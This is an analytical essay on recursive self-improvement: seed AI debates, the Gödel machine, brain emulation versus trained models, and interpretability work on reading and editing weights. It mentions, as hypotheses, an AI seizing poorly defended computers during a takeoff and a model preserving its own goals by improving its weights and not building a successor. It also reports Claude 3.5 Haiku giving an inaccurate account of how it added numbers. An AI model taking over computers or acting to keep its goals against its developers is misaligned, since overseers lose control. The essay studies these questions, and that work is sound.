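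Large language models partly support both sides. Their learning algorithm is short and general, as Yudkowsky's side would expect, and the same 200 lines of Karpathy's file can learn the names of people or of cities. But a model can do very little until it has been trained on trillions of tokens of text, most of which people wrote, and that text is human culture in a fairly literal sense. The premise that general algorithms account for much of a mind's ability (1) holds in a weaker form. A better learning algorithm would help with almost every subject, but only after the system had relearned its content or found some way to transfer it.

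### The objection from deep learning

In a comment posted the day *Hard Takeoff* appeared, a reader whom others addressed as luzr predicted that the code of a working AI would be small and that people would have optimised it well before the AI took over. The mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. An AI might be as helpless with this network as people are with the brain, whose single neurons they understand far better than the whole. Each improvement would also make the network more complex, perhaps faster than the AI's understanding could grow. Luzr granted that such an AI could still build a better one, but doubted that the word "self" would apply.

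By 2023 critics had developed this into a fuller objection. The strongest models get their abilities from a search by gradient descent, not from design. Unlike well-written software, the resulting network isn't divided into modules with clear tasks, so a change in one place can have effects anywhere. Even good tools for inspecting networks wouldn't make it as easy to alter as a program. Training a large model also costs between tens of millions and billions of dollars, which rules out quick trial and error. On this view, such a model meets none of the criteria for a seed AI, since it doesn't understand its own workings, can't rewrite them, and couldn't rely on its goals staying the same if it did. A future model might meet these criteria, but the critics argue that by then AI would long since have become dangerous or transformed the world by other means, so the ability would come too late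 to matter.

Several replies accept this description of weights but dispute the conclusion. One treats weights as compiled code, so the system would improve the training recipe and leave the weights to training. Another is that an AI could work on everything around the model, such as writing better prompts and tools, generating training data, searching for better architectures, or doing the ordinary programming that an AI company needs. Similarly, unaided humans are very bad at some logic puzzles, but without changing their brains, they invented computers and wrote programs that solve these puzzles in seconds.

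These replies succeed against the claim that a trained model can't take part in its own improvement. They leave the objection about self-understanding (2) mostly unanswered, because they rely on the ability to do AI research rather than the ability to redesign one's own mind. Much of the dispute then depends on the premise about time and resources (5). In a 2023 estimate, one sceptic assumed that an AI would test several thousand new designs, each at a cost of at least \$2 million. A single round of search would then cost many billions of dollars, and each training run would take months. Testing small models instead would reduce the cost, to the extent that the results carry over to large ones.

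Some people who accept that self-improvement is hard explain it in terms of code and data. In a conventional program, the code is relatively simple even when the data is complicated, so a programmer can improve a database's search method without reading the millions of records in it. The seed AI argument relied on the same separation. In a trained network, methods and facts share the same weights, so improving the method risks damaging the facts. This is probably the most serious form of the objection, because even a very intelligent system would lack a compact piece of text to work on.

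The lack of a simple theory of how weights work may not prevent an AI from editing them directly. It might learn to predict the effects of changes to weights, just as AI systems learned to predict how proteins fold without a simple theory of folding. A sceptic would answer that finding a useful change requires running the network on examples and measuring its errors, so one might as well use gradient descent. Experiments are needed to determine whether direct weight edits can ever take less computation than training.

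The commenter luzr made a more general argument against self-understanding by asking how many atoms it takes to simulate an atom. If a mind needs something larger than itself to model it, no mind can fully understand itself. Another commenter replied, "At most, one." An AI doesn't need to model all its weights in its head, because it can experiment on an exact running copy of itself. It can also improve one part of a system without a complete model of the rest, as engineers do all the time. So the argument about simulation fails, although being able to experiment on a copy is still far from understanding its design.

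The critics of 2023 also attacked the premise about gains (4). Larger models make better predictions, but each further improvement takes a larger multiple of the computing power, and rewriting the algorithm can't change the fact that many problems become much harder as they grow. Defenders reply that small gains on single predictions can add up. If a task has 100 steps and an error at any step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. They also point out that people learn from far less data than language models do, so there must be much better learning algorithms than today's. That makes large gains plausible, but it doesn't establish how many rounds of improvement are available or how long the gains would keep outweighing the growing difficulty.

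### The Gödel machine and the limits of proof

LessWrong's list of works on seed AI includes Jürgen Schmidhuber's paper on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that makes "Provably Optimal Self-Improvements". It is the strictest version of the idea, because the machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

The machine consists of an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own complete code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$, a formula that scores how well things go. For each possible rewrite, the proof searcher tries to prove a statement of roughly this form:

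$$E[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[u \mid \text{keep searching}].$$

The machine rewrites itself when it finds a proof that its expected score is higher if it makes the change now than if it waits. The rewrite may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher. The comparison takes into account that a better rewrite might turn up later, so the machine won't make a small improvement if waiting is provably better. Even in theory, it will miss some opportunities. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms as strong as the machine's leaves some true statements without a proof, and these may include the statement that a certain rewrite would help.

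The first difficulty in proving that a change to trained weights is an improvement is writing the axioms. They must define exactly what counts as better, and nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a sound legal argument. They must also describe the environment, which for a chatbot includes the people who use it.

Even if someone supplied both, the machine would still have to prove something about how the edited network behaves on all the inputs it might receive. Karpathy's toy network handles up to 16 tokens, each drawn from 27 possibilities, which allows $27^{16}$ or about $8 \times 10^{22}$ full-length inputs. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 million years. A full-size model with 100,000 possible tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of just 1,000 tokens.

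Mathematicians normally prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length by using its structure, such as the fact that each pass puts one more item in its final place, rather than by checking cases one by one. Nobody knows of a similar structure in a trillion trained weights that would explain why a model reasons well about law, or why it would still do so after an edit. Without one, checking that an edit preserves such a property may be as complex as the weights themselves. The same applies to the system's goals, which a seed AI was supposed to preserve through every rewrite.

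Proof is possible for some changes. A faster method of multiplying matrices gives the same results as the old one, apart from rounding, whatever numbers the matrices contain, so the proof can ignore the weights. Changes that make better use of a chip's memory are similar. But such changes make a model faster or cheaper to run without making it better at reasoning, much like Chiang's compiler, and the gains probably run out after a while. Making the model more intelligent means changing its behaviour, and those changes are the hardest to prove anything about.

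Engineers rely on tests instead. If an edited model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases, but they can't say much about other kinds of cases. The risk also accumulates with repeated self-modification. If each round has a 95% chance of preserving some important property, the chance of preserving it through 20 rounds is only about 36%. Without proofs, the Gödel machine isn't a workable plan for trained models, and long chains of self-modification are risky. The lack of proofs doesn't refute the premise of self-understanding (2) in its ordinary sense, since people improve software and neural networks all the time without proving that their changes help.

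### Whether the argument needs a seed AI

Soares and Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued in 2022 that deep learning hadn't undermined the case for concern. By their account, Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning was a seed AI, but the conclusion he cared about was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly leave humans far behind. They said he discussed self-improvement so much because his opponents thought that machines could never exceed people by much, or that growth would continue as usual after they did. In their view, the first general AI might well be too complex and messy to understand itself, but it could still be capable enough to invent dangerous technology before it worked out how its own mind functions.

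A commenter on the post objected that this rewrites history, because the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI itself. According to the comment, the institute's website still described the plan around 2006, and in a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The 1999 message and the 2002 estimates of effort support the commenter. Soares and Bensinger concede that the institute was slow to recognise how far deep learning might go. Soares remembers giving deep learning a 10 to 40% chance, in January 2015, of leading all the way to general AI.

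They are largely right about the logic. Someone can give up the premise of self-understanding (2) and still believe that AI will become far more capable than people, because ordinary training might be enough. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players without improving its own algorithm. But this supports a claim about how capable AI can become, and the seed AI argument was also about how fast AI would get there. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement the biggest factor in a hard takeoff, though "nowhere near being the only" one. His other factors included a sudden gain in computing power, such as when an AI takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. People who expected a fast takeoff mainly because a program would rewrite its own code should therefore have become less confident when the leading systems turned out to be trained networks,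 but those who relied more on the other factors have less reason to change their minds.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) goes further and argues that self-transforming AI agents "have no natural role in recursive improvement". He observes that AI research consists of tasks, which AI systems can automate like any others. One system might propose architectures, another might write training code and a third might evaluate the results. The technology as a whole then improves recursively, although no single system modifies itself. He argues that any mechanism an agent could use to improve itself would be useful to a research laboratory first, and the laboratory could apply it to any system it liked, so there would be less reason to build self-improving agents as they became easier to build.

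This removes the premise of self-understanding (2) from the argument without denying the conclusion, since Drexler considers automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. A 2008 reply to luzr made a similar point, that if an AI can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether it calls the new code "self". More recent authors use the term "recursive self-improvement" in this wider sense. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it both to an AI that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system, even when people still do most of the work.

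The difference between improving a model and replacing it still matters if the model has goals of its own. The model could train a successor from random weights without understanding any of them, but it would have no guarantee that the successor would share its goals. It might therefore hesitate to build a replacement, just as people worry about building a system whose goals may differ from theirs. It would then have a motive to improve its existing weights, even if training new ones were easier.

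## How improving a model compares with improving an emulated brain

If a model had goals of its own and acted to preserve them, it would have to improve its existing weights, and an emulated person would face a similar task. Suppose a company scans the brain of a good AI researcher, runs the emulation and asks it to make itself more intelligent. The emulated researcher can look up the strength of every connection in its brain, but it knows no more about brains than living neuroscientists do, so it has little idea which connections to change. A language model with the same talent for research would be in much the same position with its trillion weights. Reasons to doubt that the emulated researcher could soon redesign its own mind are therefore also reasons to doubt that the model could.

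The comparison works well for the contents of the two files, but less well for the tools and knowledge engineers have for changing them.

### The sizes of a brain, a genome and a model

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, vary more. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives more than 100 trillion, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses 170 trillion. The model in the running example has 1 trillion weights, so the brain has at least 100 times as many synapses as the model has weights.

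A synapse also takes more space to describe than a weight. A weight takes 16 bits, and its connections don't need to be stored because the architecture determines which numbers it multiplies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows about 100 bits per synapse for its strength, type and connection point, or roughly 2 petabytes in total, 1,000 times as much as the model's weights. This estimate is rough. If only the strengths mattered and 5 bits were enough for each, 100 trillion synapses would take up about 60 terabytes, only 30 times as much as the model.

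The genome is the candidate for the brain's source code. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so it takes up about 775 megabytes. This is an upper limit on the size of the brain's inherited instructions, because the genome also builds the rest of the body. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, since it has only one bit for every 16,000 synapses. People therefore inherit rules for growing a brain and learning with it, and experience and chance supply most of the detail.

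Under the preferred-form rule, the genome is the brain's source code for the purposes of evolution, because evolution has improved brains only by changing genomes. The genome would be much less useful to an engineer with an emulation, because the emulation starts from an adult brain and includes no process that turns DNA into neurons. Anyone can download the human genome, but nobody knows which letters to change to get a brain that learns faster.

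### Emulation with and without understanding

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how to emulate a brain. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would use the images to map the connections between neurons. Engineers would then combine the map with a computer model of each type of neuron and run the result on a very large computer. Bostrom thought this would require sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

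Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, quotes Hanson's argument for a similar view in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Hanson argues that because brains exist to process signals, evolution should have made the parts that do it robust and kept them mostly separate from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Engineers could build artificial ears and eyes because the natural ones have this separation. On this view, once scientists know how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, they can emulate the cells one by one. The brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so nobody would need a theory of how the brain thinks.

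Byrnes points out that an emulation made this way would have very strange source code, consisting of billions of entries that each list a numbered neuron's properties and its connections to other numbered neurons. He would rather work out how the brain learns before emulating one. The source code would then look like an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with readable learning algorithms and variables named "value function" or "prediction error vector". It would be accompanied by enormous tables of unreadable numbers from the scan of one person, which would hold that person's memories, beliefs and desires. The division between code and tables is much like the one between Karpathy's 200 lines of code and his 4,192 weights.

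He expects the readable part to be fairly small. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so he estimates that the brain's algorithms have at most a few thousand distinct components. This limit is rough because genes act in combination and much of the DNA that controls them lies outside the protein-coding parts.

One kind of emulation would be much easier to improve than the other. With only the long list of neurons, engineers could run the person and make copies, but Byrnes expects that random changes would mostly break the emulation. With the learning algorithms, they could train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace the innate drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. Byrnes considers the first kind much safer, since nobody could modify it, and wishes it were feasible, but he doubts that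 anyone could make an emulation work without understanding it.

His reasons come from cases in which neuroscientists tried to explain a behaviour from the cells up. When a mammal suckles her young, certain neurons fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes her milk flow. The pulses are easy to describe, but even after researchers had worked out which questions to answer, they needed another twenty years to build a model that produced the pulses from the properties of the cells. Part of the explanation was that the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

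Another case is the aversion that animals develop to a food if they become sick hours after eating it. A new taste starts chemical changes in certain neurons that last up to eight hours. Someone who measured those neurons assuming that only the last few seconds mattered would get data that made no sense. Decades of work haven't fully explained even the thirty or so neurons that control a lobster's stomach, according to a book that Byrnes quotes but says he hasn't checked. In all these cases the researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, but the makers of an emulation that thought badly would often not know which measurement they had left out.

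If Hanson is right, emulations could arrive long before anyone understands them, and would then be harder to improve than language models. If Byrnes is right, a working emulation will come with the brain's learning algorithm in readable form, and engineers could improve the emulation by changing that algorithm and training again, much as they do with a language model.

A commenter on the post proposed a way to avoid the detailed neuroscience. Researchers would record a mouse's behaviour and surroundings in great detail, then train an artificial network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way. Such an emulation would be a trained network with a known recipe, so improving it would be the same kind of work as improving any other model. The commenter pointed out that networks trained on pictures with human descriptions already copy part of the human visual system in this way. A language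 model trained on human writing is perhaps also a very crude emulation of the people who wrote it.

### How an emulation might improve

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that people will still understand brains poorly when the first emulations arrive, so nobody can usefully reorganise them "beyond a limited set of tweaks". He still expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly through copying. A firm trains one emulation for a job and makes a million copies, and most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. A typical emulation also runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human. A company can copy and speed up a language model too, so these gains don't depend on whether either kind of system can redesign itself.

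Hanson also expects emulations to become inflexible with experience, and after a few centuries of subjective time to be unable to compete with younger ones. The remedy is to start again from a younger copy or a new scan. A company whose model has become hard to adapt after many rounds of fine-tuning can also start again, and can change the training recipe before it does.

Hanson (2016) defended his pessimism about redesigning emulated brains on a mailing list, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*. He compared the brain to badly organised financial software from decades ago, of which only the compiled code survives. Even with dozens of such programs, he argued, it would be very hard to extract a general financial system. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that a brain, unlike financial software, organises itself. It builds its detailed structure from a small number of principles, and an engineer would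 need to know only those. He also considered the brain highly modular, because a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass large parts of it and move a limb. Hanson answered that compiled programs for statistical learning would be just as hard to decipher, that one result with electrodes doesn't show the brain is more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether the principles would work without much more detail.

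The small size of the genome supports Smigrodzki's claim that the principles take up much less space than the memories. But the principles are of little use to an engineer who doesn't know them. The makers of a language model know the corresponding principles, because they wrote the training code.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only more like the original person. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

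He still thought emulation could lead to progress, because large groups of fast emulations might do AI research more quickly than humans, and emulations might teach people a great deal about the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes loading a scanned brain into a computer and then enhancing its processes. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that scientists could run some experiments on emulated brains before trying them in living tissue. So even if people couldn't redesign the first emulations initially, they might be able to before long.

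Others have been more optimistic about improving emulations. In a 2012 survey, the researcher Kaj Sotala grouped emulations and designed AIs as "digital minds" and included better algorithms, new mental modules and altered motivations among the advantages that both could have over humans. According to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explored at length how an emulation might bootstrap itself to superintelligence on a sufficiently powerful computer. An emulation can be changed in these ways because it is software, but someone still has to find changes that help.

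One way to improve an emulated brain requires almost no understanding of how it works. Engineers make many copies, change each slightly at random, test them all, keep the best and repeat. Most changes to a working brain will do harm, but with enough copies, the best can still outperform the original. Suppose a random change lowers a test score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 copies will typically score about half a point below the original, while the best of 1,000 will typically score about 1.2 points above it.

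Hanson doubted that this would achieve much, because he considered brains fragile. A reader of his book objected that people can live with only one hemisphere, and that electrical stimulation already seems to improve performance on some narrow tasks. The hemisphere example is weak evidence, because surviving damage is different from becoming more intelligent. But the method works if even a few changes in a thousand help, and it would be surprising if none did.

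Testing is probably the harder problem. Finding out whether a copy has become a better researcher requires giving it research to do, perhaps for months of subjective time. The changes might also alter the copies' values in ways that an intelligence test wouldn't detect. Many copies would be mentally damaged, which would be a grave wrong if emulations are conscious. People willing to do this to copies of themselves may also be less cautious than others.

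### What complete wiring maps have taught

Since 1986, neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the whole nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulating small animals, told the McGovern Institute that scientists still haven't emulated the worm's brain activity, and concluded that a wiring diagram alone contains too little information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. In 2023, a Princeton group activated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often spread in ways the wiring diagram didn't predict, partly because neurons release molecules that reach other neurons without a synapse.

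*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It notes that nobody has yet recorded the full brain of any organism at the level of single cells. Engineers don't have this problem with a language model, because the weights and the architecture are enough to run it.

Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In October 2024, a large collaboration published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. The map took hundreds of scientists six years, according to the McGovern Institute, and researchers expect mapping a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

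Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation on this map in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. Each neuron added up its incoming signals, with the total gradually decaying, and fired when the total reached a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determined how strongly one affected the other, and the chemical a neuron releases determined whether it excited or inhibited its targets. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons a real fly uses to start feeding. This counts somewhat against Byrnes, because the simulation ignored nearly all the complications he lists. But feeding involves a fairly short path from taste to movement, and the simulated fly couldn't learn.

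Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used gradient descent on a different part of the fly, its visual system. They knew how 64 types of cell there connect, but not the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they treated those properties as weights and trained the network to detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The method worked because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do the same for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

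The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue so far covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of its brain. The MICrONS project, which produced the map, published its main results in April 2025. The map has about half a billion synapses, and before slicing the tissue the researchers recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. By combining the map with these recordings, they found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. This finding helps describe how the cortex is organised, but it is far from explaining how a mouse recognises a cat, and it doesn't show which synapses to change to make the mouse see better.

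Better data might not be enough either. In a 2017 experiment, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers that people already understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong, so they could record every part of the chip at every moment. They then removed the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Nearly half of the removals had no effect, and nearly half stopped all three games. A few stopped only one game, and a careless researcher might have concluded that some transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong. Such a transistor actually carries out a small step that only one of the games happened to need.

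The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none of them revealed how the chip works, which an engineering student can learn from its design documents. The experiment suggests that access to every weight may not be enough to understand a language model, although researchers have better methods for trained networks than the ones Jonas and Kording tested. But people can improve a system without understanding it, as they routinely do when they train neural networks with gradient descent.

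### Which of the two is easier to work on

A trained model and an emulated brain are equally easy to copy exactly. An emulation is a file, so its owner can save it before an experiment and restore it afterwards, which is impossible with a living brain. The file is much larger than a model's, but that affects only the cost of storage.

An engineer can also read every value in both, though the model has an advantage because its list of weights is complete. The emulation contains only what its makers thought to measure. But a new language model comes with no description of what its parts do, whereas neuroscientists have spent more than a century naming many regions of the brain and working out their rough functions. An engineer who wants to change an emulation's vision therefore at least knows where to look.

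The model's parts are simpler and more alike than the brain's. Its layers repeat the same few operations, so a trick that makes one layer faster usually works in all of them. The brain has thousands of types of cell. Byrnes mentions one arrangement in which three neurons meet where two normally would, and one of them sends signals through the branch that usually receives them. An improvement that works for one type of cell may not work for another.

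The model's greatest advantage in improving its existing weights is the gradient. A small step of length $\epsilon$ against the gradient $g$ lowers the error by about $\epsilon |g|$. A step of the same length in a random direction changes the error by about $\epsilon |g| \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. With $d$ weights, $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so for a trillion weights a random step has about a millionth of the effect, and half the time it raises the error. The best of 1,000 random steps lowers the error about three millionths as much as the gradient step does. Copying, varying and selecting would therefore need roughly 300,000 rounds of 1,000 copies to match one step of gradient descent. That one step takes only about three times as much computation as running the model on the same examples.

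This overstates the problem for an emulation, since a sensible experimenter would vary broad features, such as how strongly one chemical acts throughout the brain, rather than individual synapses. With only 100 such features, a random step has about a tenth of the effect of the best one, and selection becomes practical. But this method can only find improvements made by broad changes, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight separately.

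An emulation could have gradients too. Lappalainen's fly network did, and any simulation with smooth equations has them in principle, but they would be hard to use in practice. Real neurons either fire or don't, so a tiny change in a synapse often has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Simulating an hour of thought in one-millisecond steps takes 3.6 million steps, and the calculation has to trace the error back through all of them. The error is also hard to define. A language model's training text provides the right next token at every step, but researchers have no equivalent record of how a person's neurons should fire to produce a better idea. They could use exam answers instead, which would give much less information per hour of simulation.

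Testing a model takes much less computation than testing an emulated brain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time as a network of simplified neurons would take about $10^{18}$ operations per second, and more detailed emulations would take far more. One minute of thought would then take about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights needs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per token, or $10^{15}$ for a 500-token answer, so the minute of emulated thought takes as many operations as 60,000 such answers. Engineers can also try a new recipe on a model with a thousandth of the weights. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a human, but an emulated mouse brain couldn't be used to test whether a change improves human abilities such as legal reasoning.

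A company can repeat a model's whole training, but nobody can do the same for a brain emulated from a scan. That would require simulating the growth of an embryo, with dividing cells and changing gene activity, which is probably harder than emulating an adult brain. Someone would then have to raise the simulated child. If all this were possible at 1,000 times human speed, twenty years of development would take about a week, less than the training of a large model. So the main disadvantage of an emulated brain here is that nobody knows how to rerun its development, rather than the length of a human childhood.

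An emulated person has one clear advantage over a language model, because people keep learning as they work, and from far fewer examples than gradient descent needs. The emulated researcher could become better at its job by reading a few books, without knowing anything about its synapses. A language model keeps what it learns from a prompt only if its scaffold stores the lesson or someone retrains the model. An emulation may therefore have a better learning method than a model, even though nobody can yet read or change that method.

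Engineers who want to change a model's training recipe, for example by trying a different update rule, know which lines of code to replace, but nobody yet knows what the corresponding rule in the human brain is.

A model is most like an emulated brain when it has its weights but not its training recipe, as with a copy on a stranger's computer. It can't rerun its own training, and its knowledge may be about as hard to read as an emulated person's. But standard software can compute its gradients, and anyone can look up how to train a network of its type, whereas an emulated researcher would first have to discover how its own brain learns.

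## How far trained weights can be read and edited with human methods

A system that had its weights but not its training recipe could still try to read them, find the part responsible for some behaviour, and change it, as a programmer would with unfamiliar code. Researchers have tried this on language models, with better tools than neuroscientists have for studying brains. They can follow some of the calculations and make some precise changes, but neither has yet given them a way to make a model more capable in general.

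### Why weights are hard to read

In a language model, a neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in the MLP, the block that processes each position separately. Most neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the text, which researchers call features, and a single feature usually involves many neurons. This makes it hard to read a network the obvious way, by labelling one neuron at a time. If one neuron responded only to French and another only to dogs, labelling them would be slow but simple.

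The main explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two numbers for three features. It can assign the features directions in the plane that are 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If only the first feature is present, the layer holds $(1, 0)$. Measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and if the next step turns negative numbers into zeros, the reading is exactly right. If the first two features are present together, the layer holds $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. The arrangement works well when features seldom occur together, and most topics in a text are rare enough for that. But neither number means anything by itself, since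 each depends on more than one feature.

A network can have mixed neurons without using superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, its features could be at right angles to each other but rotated relative to the neurons. Reading the features would then only require finding the right axes, whereas features in superposition also interfere with each other.

Ordinary training doesn't discourage such tangles, because gradient descent only lowers the prediction error, and a tangled network can predict as well as a tidy one. The units that engineers build into the architecture also don't have to match the functional parts that training produces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that the functional parts of a small model's attention layers typically extend across several attention heads, the separate units into which the architecture divides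 each of those layers.

### Tracing how a model adds two numbers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with mixed neurons by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks. It takes the internal numbers $x$ at some layer and computes a long list of feature strengths,

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then rebuilds the output of the original blocks as a weighted sum of the features that remain. Gradient descent trains it to match the original output while keeping few features active. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. People label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

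The researchers then trace a circuit, the chain of features that leads to one particular answer. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is the strength of $s$ times the weight of the connection between them, $a_s w_{s \to t}$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Removing the weak connections typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

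When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a kind of table entry, "6 + 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. It has apparently memorised the table of one-digit sums, as schoolchildren do, but it doesn't carry the 1.

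To check this, the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6" in the original model. It then answered 98, keeping the same tens digit but changing the last digit as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, but the same logic would predict 92. The traced circuit therefore seems largely right but incomplete.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how people, and presumably the training text, explain addition, but it isn't what the model did. At least in this case, the model had no access to its own calculation and would have needed the researchers' tools to find out how it adds.

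The "6 + 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998. Because the model uses the same feature for many purposes, improving it could help with all of them, but an edit designed for arithmetic could also introduce errors into citations.

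### How much of a model's behaviour these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why.

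A stricter test replaces the MLP blocks with the transcoder and runs the modified model. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model, and the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They left out the easy cases, in which the original model's confidence was above 80%, so the share for ordinary text would probably be higher.

Other studies report higher figures. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, but only on small sets of prompts from one narrow kind of task. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that its transcoders for two small open models account for 70 to 80% of the variation in the output of the MLP blocks. That figure measures how well they approximate the blocks' output, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026)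 distinguishes from replacing the model as a whole. A full replacement may do worse, because small errors in one layer can grow in the layers after it. Shi and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, a related tool for extracting features, scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests even when their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the features a model uses.

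Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. They train these pieces so that any given input needs only a few, and any combination of the rest can be removed without changing the output. Their model has 67 million weights, about 15,000 times fewer than the trillion-weight model in the running example. The method split it into about 10,000 working pieces, an average of 205 of which mattered for each token.

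When the researchers wholly or partly removed the unneeded pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, depending on the method of removal. The original model had already reached those losses after only 8 to 27% of its training. By this measure, most of what it learned in the rest of its training depends on details that the decomposition misses. A determined search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal wrecked the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which has about 120 times as many weights, so model size may be a smaller obstacle than making the decomposition complete.

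### Models trained to be readable

Engineers could also train a model to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and can't easily take part in dozens of unrelated calculations.

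They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it was single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss.

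The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets to close at the end of a list, one model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text. The average gets weaker in a long list, so they predicted that the model would fail to detect that one list was inside another. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. For a small task, being able to predict such a failure is close to what a programmer means by understanding code.

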